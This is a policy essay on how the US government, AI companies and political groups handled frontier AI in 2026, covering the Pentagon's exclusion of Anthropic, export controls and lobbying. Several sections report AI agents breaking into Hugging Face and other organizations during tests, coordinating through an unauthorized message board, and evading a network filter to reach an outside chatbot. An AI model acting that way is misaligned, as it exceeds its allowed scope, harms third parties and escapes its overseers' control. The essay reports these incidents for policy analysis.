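### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States came closest to compelling a developer in a dispute over contract terms. Claude, Anthropic's model, was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The company thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

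Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Officials said commanders couldn't rely on software that might refuse a lawful task. They had examples of Claude declining requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. They didn't accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with its model.

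In late February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other because they implied Claude was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic still refused, and the administration chose to exclude the company rather than use the Act. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

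Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to remove its model's restrictions. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were usual terms and that it didn't supply an unrestricted Claude.

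Anthropic challenged the exclusion in court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government designated the company a supply chain risk in March under two statutes, and that the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
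| Who counts as a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how it works |
| Ruling | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech claim | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public views | The government had acted because Anthropic refused its terms |

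In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and the two judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media, she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

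The majority's reading is very broad. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The judges still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI supplier trains its models, and most send updates, so officials could probably use the same reasoning against any developer that insists on its own limits.

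Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

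The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It doesn't bar the rest of the federal government or ordinary customers from using Claude. In October Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share offerings in history, so losing the Pentagon's business had evidently not deterred investors.

The dispute also suggests why a government might not want to nationalize AI laboratories. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI and others were willing to replace it. If the laboratories merged into one national project, the military would have a single supplier and could no longer threaten to take its business elsewhere. It would need other ways to control the project, such as a say in who runs it.

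### Shares without control

Since Trump returned to office, the government has announced 43 deals for company shares or rights to acquire them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The companies include chip firms, mining companies and developers of quantum computers. Many of the deals use structures whose legal authority hasn't been tested in court. Earlier governments usually took such stakes during wars or crises and with the approval of Congress, as they did with banks in 2008. A Cato Institute analyst said in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that this administration has done it without Congress.

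The largest investment is in Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Mint later valued the shares at about $41 billion. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It has more control over U.S. Steel through a single "golden share", which is worth far less but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

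Officials can also influence a company without owning any of it. Days before the Intel deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The executive then agreed to the stake and kept his job. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Semafor then reported that he was considering one anyway.

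In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to go further. In July Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. By early December no one had publicly announced a federal stake in any of the three companies.

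Anthropic stayed out of the June plan and in October promised 5% of its shares to its own fund, in which the government would have no part. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce. Shareholders still have to approve the fund, which could give money to charities or directly to groups of people.

These plans have a different purpose from the takeovers in the scenarios. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project imagined officials who want to decide what a company builds, who may see it and how fast the work goes. A public wealth fund would give citizens part of the profits, and its supporters are mostly responding to worries about jobs and inequality. A 5% holding without special rights would not let officials delay a training run. It could make them less willing to delay one, because the delay would cost the public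 money. The Cato analyst's complaint about the government owning part of the companies it regulates would apply here too.

### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project draws heavily on the example of the Manhattan Project. He thinks superintelligence will decide wars and that the state will not leave such a weapon to private owners, which he compares to letting Uber improvise an atomic bomb. He argues that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have that much power. He also thinks regulators will be too slow for a crisis that changes every week, so the country will need a chain of command.

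Critics of his essay replied that most technologies armies depend on were developed without a Manhattan Project. Tanks and missiles need steel, electricity and computers, which governments buy from private industry. Governments keep the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the rest of the supply chain open. If AI is like electricity, the armed forces can buy a commercial model and add their own secret data and tools, so they have no reason to own the company that makes it.

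Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that a model's weights, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a hard drive. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of scarce chips, and a thief who gets the weights doesn't need to do that training. In this respect the weights resemble enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to produce. On this view the state has to guard the laboratories, which brings it close to running them.

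The disagreement is mostly about whether a trained model is dangerous by itself or only becomes so after the military adds something to it. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents support Aschenbrenner's view that the model itself is dangerous, because those agents needed no secret military equipment. But he also expected models with openly published weights to fall well behind, and by mid-2026 one assessment put the best Chinese ones only three to six months behind the leading American models. If that assessment is right, even perfect security in American laboratories would delay China by only months, which is a weak reason to nationalize the industry.

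The funding differs too, since the government paid for all of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion today. Anthropic raised more than that in a single round, from investors who expect it to sell Claude widely. Aschenbrenner allowed for civilian products, but only after the most dangerous period. A government that imposed such a wait would have to compensate any owners it bought out, and either replace the private money or persuade investors to be patient. Congress might pay in an emergency, but the cost is a good reason to try cheaper forms of control first.

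The Manhattan Project also used private contractors, so Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing is more reasonable than it sounds. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the works and everything they produced, and DuPont couldn't sell plutonium to anyone else. Anthropic owns Claude and kept selling it after the Pentagon stopped buying it. Under the Hanford model, American AI companies would lose the freedom to own their models and sell them to other customers. No government action before December 2026 took that freedom away.

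### How each prediction stands

Bostrom's claim cannot be tested yet because experts still disagree about how close superintelligence is. He was too pessimistic about monitoring. He reasoned that officials can most easily watch projects that need a lot of physical equipment, but he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. Leading developers now need data centres that satellites can photograph, so by his own reasoning they are easy to find. He was probably too optimistic about the speed of nationalization, because after the steel case an American president could not count on nationalizing anything "promptly" unless Congress had already authorized it.

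Carrigan instead criticizes Bostrom for writing as if technology firms were not already part of the national security system. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this criticism, because the Pentagon was already using Claude for classified work when the dispute began.

Hogarth's broader forecast has largely come true. The US government's stake in Intel is a clear case of a state protecting a national champion, and in 2025 Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, to support its own companies. Washington's treatment of Anthropic fits the forecast less well, since a government that simply wanted its champions to win would not have told defence contractors to drop one of them.

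Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project has until the end of 2028 to come true. A scorecard published in mid-2026, two years after his essay, graded eight of his predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It rated the government project as open because national security agencies were more involved but no such project existed. An evaluation from March 2026 graded the essay's claims more broadly. Both relied heavily on Claude for the research, so they are weaker evidence than two independent human assessments would be.

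"Open" is the right grade, but some parts of the forecast are closer to coming true than others. The Pentagon's $46 billion request is far below the trillions Aschenbrenner expected, the laboratories have not merged, and the few hundred researchers he expected to move to a secret site have not done so. For the forecast to come true, nearly everything he predicted about the project would have to happen in the next two years, though he did expect a sudden change.

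*AI 2027* has clearly failed in one prediction so far, that China would begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. Nothing public indicates that it did. Chinese developers still compete with one another, and two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the scenario, officials direct nearly every new chip to one collective, whereas real officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips to help domestic chipmakers. The Chinese state does influence its technology firms. For example, a state investor holds 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board, but that arrangement dates from 2021, too early to count as the change the scenario predicted. Officials could have started a secret scheme for sharing research, but the giant new development zone in the scenario would be hard to hide.

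The American part of *AI 2027* was more accurate. The defence contracts it predicted came more than a year early and went to four companies. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act about eighteen months earlier than the threat comes in the scenario. He wanted to remove a company's limits on its model, while the fictional officials want to concentrate computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain accepts the government's contract to stay on good terms with the president. *AI 2027* did not predict that a leading company would refuse. The committee, the clearances and the nationalization memo are all set in 2027, so they cannot be tested yet.

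The same writers separately forecast that major government intervention was unlikely before someone automated the work of a research engineer. That forecast has held if "major" means directing what a company develops, but it is harder to defend if excluding a leading developer from all defence work also counts.

Convergence Analysis came closest to describing what happened, because by 2026 the US government had used or threatened nearly every form of control short of ownership. Its prediction was also the easiest to get right, because it offered thirteen groups of tools and set no dates. Its claim that control would grow progressively has proved only partly right. Trump dropped compulsory reporting in 2025, and he took up equity stakes largely for industrial and financial reasons. The reader who thought that a frightened government would ignore the obstacles to full nationalization may still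 be right, but the US government in 2026 was not frightened enough to do so.

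## How governments reacted to the alarming models and incidents of 2026

The US government had more reason for alarm about AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, though it may not have been frightened enough to nationalize any AI company. Anthropic built a model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. Agents built on OpenAI's models attacked outside organizations. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations to help push a slow government into acting forcefully, and these events are the first good test of that prediction.

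A forceful response would be a government using the law to halt a model's training or release, requiring developers to get a licence, or taking over a developer. These measures bind companies even if they object, unlike hearings, investigations and signed promises, which can still lead to binding measures.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in early April and gave it only to selected companies, so they could fix their software before attackers could get similar models. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met its own banks that Friday.

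The same day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This made the restriction sound like a concession to the government. But Anthropic had already decided on the restriction when it announced the model, after talking to officials about what the model could do, so it isn't clear how much the government influenced that decision.

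Over the next few weeks the administration seemed to be moving towards compulsory controls. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organizations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to require Pentagon safety tests for models used by federal, state and local government. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) recalls that some officials compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI". That would have meant licensing, because the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go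 on sale.

The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to see Trump sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft order overnight. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a slightly weaker version on 2 June, eight weeks after the bank meeting. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", organizations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The May draft had allowed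 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it would expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200, a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed.

The order states only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing system, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Lennett reads the order as forbidding such a system, which goes further than its wording.

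Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, roughly on schedule. The White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the tests are or what officials do when a model does badly.

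### Eighteen days under export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, models it had just released. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable alone had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

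The government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The fear was that users could then access the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

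The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, as Mayer Brown notes, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether the mere possibility of access to a model's output could count as a "release" under the department's rules. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

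Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June by letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to the letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). He withdrew the restriction on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable to the public but Mythos 5 only to vetted American organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Another developer limited the launch of its own new models at the government's request, although it had no such letter.

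Lutnick's letter was formally a licensing requirement, but it had the effect of a binding halt. It came within days of the release, much faster than a new law or regulation could have. Anyone who expected the US government to be unable to stop a frontier model was wrong.

This action was still far from the response Aschenbrenner had in mind. It applied to one company, lasted eighteen days and rested on a disputed technical finding. It also wasn't part of a consistent move towards safety. That same week, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the White House curbed the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could have helped check the finding. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in a statute.

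### Hugging Face and Medicare

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, communicating through an unauthorized message board. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

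Officials did less about these incidents than they had about Fable. No federal agency stopped either company from training or releasing models. In early September, about eight weeks after the attack, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, which would mean the attack didn't cause it. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

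The June order was also poorly suited to the attack. In one section, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But that section is about criminals who direct an AI at a target, whereas OpenAI had set its agents a test and the agents chose to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September and then opened an inquiry. The delay of about three months was mostly due to late disclosure, not official inattention. California's SB 53 doesn't close this gap in disclosure, because it has developers report incidents to the state and not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

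### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump opposed restraint more openly as the incidents accumulated. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Three days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but no one can enforce it in court. It closely resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023 but adds outside auditors. Trump also signed a binding executive order that day, which requires federal agencies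 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It is also supposed to consider improvements to how companies report AI breaches, but only those that existing law allows.

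Clayton thought the main danger was that America might not be first, saying "the risk of not being first is high". He thinks America can deal with the other risks better if it is in the lead. Bostrom had expected intelligence agencies to take an interest in advanced AI. In 2026 the NSA became responsible for classifying models and the head of the intelligence agencies for coordinating policy, but neither was responsible for slowing AI development.

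### Who slowed down first

The companies did, in every case but one.

| Event | What the developer did | What governments did | Delay of the official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic restricted it from the start | US officials warned banks; Trump signed a voluntary testing order | Same week for the warning; eight weeks for the order |
| Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, June | Anthropic judged the finding minor and kept the model on sale | Commerce Department required a licence for foreign users | Days |
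| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI contained the agents and paused some training in August | Senate investigation, then a voluntary accord | About eight weeks; eleven weeks |
| Access to Medicare portal, June | OpenAI disclosed it in September | Australia opened an inquiry | About three months before officials knew |
| Agent evaded a network filter, 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most work on its best models | The same accord, then the task force | Nine days; two weeks |

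OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press connected that pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, so the 20 September incident may not have been the only reason for it. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal.

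The companies had clear reasons to act first. They saw the logs, and they had to answer to customers and to the organizations their agents had broken into. No law required them to pause, but they also gave up little by doing so, at least in August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, so its competitors gained little time. A company that pauses alone can restart whenever it likes, and it can't make a rival stop. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

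In September 2026 the leading companies were asking to slow down, or at least saying they would, while the president promised not to hold them back. This reverses the roles in *AI 2027*, where officials and the public become frightened by what a company is building and the company resists. None of the six works anticipated this combination.

### Are warning shots too weak, or were these too small?

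On one reading of 2026, warning shots don't lead to binding action. Instead, politicians hold hearings, companies promise to do better, and the government goes back to worrying about China. The reaction to Hugging Face fits this reading well. It also fits Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, since the government relied on voluntary promises again, as it had in 2023, despite a far more serious provocation.

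The June directive was a binding order issued within days of a report about one model's safeguards, with no known victim, while an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company led to an accord. The kind of danger officials thought they saw explains this difference better than the severity of the events does. Lutnick could describe Fable as a weapon that foreigners might use, and export law gave him a way to act. That law didn't apply as clearly when an American company's agents attacked another American company, and Trump thought that any general restraint would help China. If this explanation is right, Washington will act forcefully to keep a model from its rivals but hesitate to protect anyone from the model itself. This is only a hypothesis, since there is just one forceful case, and the administration's bad relations with Anthropic may also have made officials quicker to act.

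Alternatively, the incidents may have been too small or too recent to test the scenarios' predictions. Nobody is known to have died, and the public couldn't see the damage, whereas the Covid response that Aschenbrenner used as his example came when hospitals were filling up. Clayton's task force hasn't reported yet, and Congress often takes years to act.

Lack of time alone doesn't adequately explain why Congress hasn't passed a law, though. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had deformed thousands of babies abroad, had nearly gone on general sale in the United States. Congress passed a much stricter drug law that October, using a bill it already had. It had a bill in 2026 too. Two members introduced the FRONTIER Act ten days after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had not passed by early December, more than four months later. But photographs of the children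 had frightened the whole country in 1962, and the Hugging Face attack produced nothing comparable. So the size of the harm, or at least its visibility, may well matter more than how much time has passed.

The explanation that the incidents were too small can't be tested without a threshold for what counts as large enough. The scenario writers did not treat mass deaths as necessary. A standard example of a warning shot was an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, and agents have now done roughly that. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo is enough to bring in the oversight committee, even though nobody has been hurt. Officials would have fair reason to react more strongly to the fictional model, which is considerably more capable than anything known in 2026, but the memo is less direct evidence than an actual break-in.

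For incidents of this size, the Hugging Face case contradicts the expectation that a frightening event would make the state act forcefully, while the Fable case partly supports it. The expectation can't yet be tested for a disaster with many victims. Aschenbrenner's sudden change could still come by 2028, and officials have learned from the June letter how to begin one quickly. The Commerce Department withdrew the letter so soon that courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and a frightened official could send another without waiting for Congress.

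## Companies, parties and voters as forces on AI policy

Overnight lobbying preceded President Trump's weakened testing order of June 2026, which suggests that people outside government influenced its response to an alarming model. Scenario writers gave such people very little space. In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and about a year later a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The story contains little else about voters and almost nothing about how the two parties might differ.

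### What developers asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability. By early 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking for this in public, according to itbb's blog post on AI lobbying, *The Influence Machine*. That March the company proposed that federal law protect developers from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with government testers. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

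AI developers opposed some state bills and supported others. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and also asked for a federal law. Both laws require disclosure but, unlike SB 1047, do not prohibit any model releases.

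In 2026 developers asked for more regulation. Anthropic wanted a law letting the government block unsafe models, and OpenAI's executives called for federal safety rules. They may have changed their minds after their own AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, or they may have wanted a mild federal law before the states passed stricter ones. Their statements fit both explanations, so a better test would be whether they support a specific bill that would cost them money or slow them down.

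Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord in September, but he and his wife had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)). OpenAI said the donation was personal.

### Lobbyists and what they cost

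Federal lobbyists have to report which subjects they work on. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched these reports in *Generative Influence*, written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Organizations they represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
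| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

The increase in AI lobbying began in the year after ChatGPT's release. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring in 2025, led by the US Chamber of Commerce with 91 lobbyists and Microsoft with 63. But the count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once, so a hospital's lobbyist who worked briefly on diagnostic software counts as much as one who worked only on frontier models.

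The AI developers themselves still spend fairly little on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. The group also estimated that the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

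Of the two main developers, Anthropic has increased its lobbying spending faster. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Over the first nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million. Anthropic was excluded from defence work despite outspending OpenAI.

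Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Congress passed no general AI law between 2020 and 2022 either, when the number of lobbyists was flat. It also failed to pass a ban on state AI laws, the measure that much of the industry wanted most. An industry that could control Congress would have got that ban. The lobbyists may well have helped to stop or weaken particular bills, but one would have to compare drafts and meetings to find out. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about the 2026 figures, and adds that a company that lists a bill in its report may support or oppose it.

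### The rival political committees

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The method is to raise a very large sum and spend it opposing a few critics and supporting allies in both parties. Leading the Future wants light federal AI rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter safeguards.

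Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). By July its three committees had disclosed only $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks such spending. The announced total includes money raised by affiliates that don't have to name their donors, and it may also count pledges. The two networks together claimed to have raised more than $200 million.

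| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to its nonprofit arm |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 |

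The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the Public First total is the group's own. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a narrower count by the writer Molly White, which put AI spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Some of the gap is probably money for state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's next governor.

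According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave Public First $20 million on condition that the group not use it on elections. The condition restricts campaign spending less than it seems to, because the donation lets Public First spend more of its other money on campaigns. In the second quarter, the group's nonprofit arm gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats.

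Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates don't measure influence. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

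Leading the Future's side lost the only contested general election on which it spent heavily. Committees linked to the group spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Groups that favour AI safety spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026), and about $15 million of that came from Public First. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said he wouldn't follow either side. Lasher was a former aide to the retiring congressman, which may have helped him more than any advertisement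 about AI. The race is therefore poor evidence that Leading the Future's spending decided the result, though it suggests that outspending an opponent by two to one isn't enough to win.

Attacks of this kind can also work by frightening other legislators, which vote totals wouldn't show. Here, the donors seem to have backed down before legislators did. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

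Public First more plausibly changed a result in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a close primary. The group also helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Rutinel took a Republican's seat in a very good year for Democrats, so he might have won without the money.

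Candidates don't always support the policies favoured by the groups that back them. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican whom Leading the Future had backed, endorsed the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, called for federal guardrails.

### Divisions inside both parties

Republican technology investors want one light national standard and rapid construction. Republican populists distrust large technology companies about as much as many Democrats do, and Republican governors want to keep their states' own laws. In June 2025, 17 of those governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the proposed ban on state AI laws. Shortly afterward, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to the Brennan Center, Altman gave the legal maximum to several politicians,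 including Thom Tillis, the Republican senator who cast the only vote to keep it.

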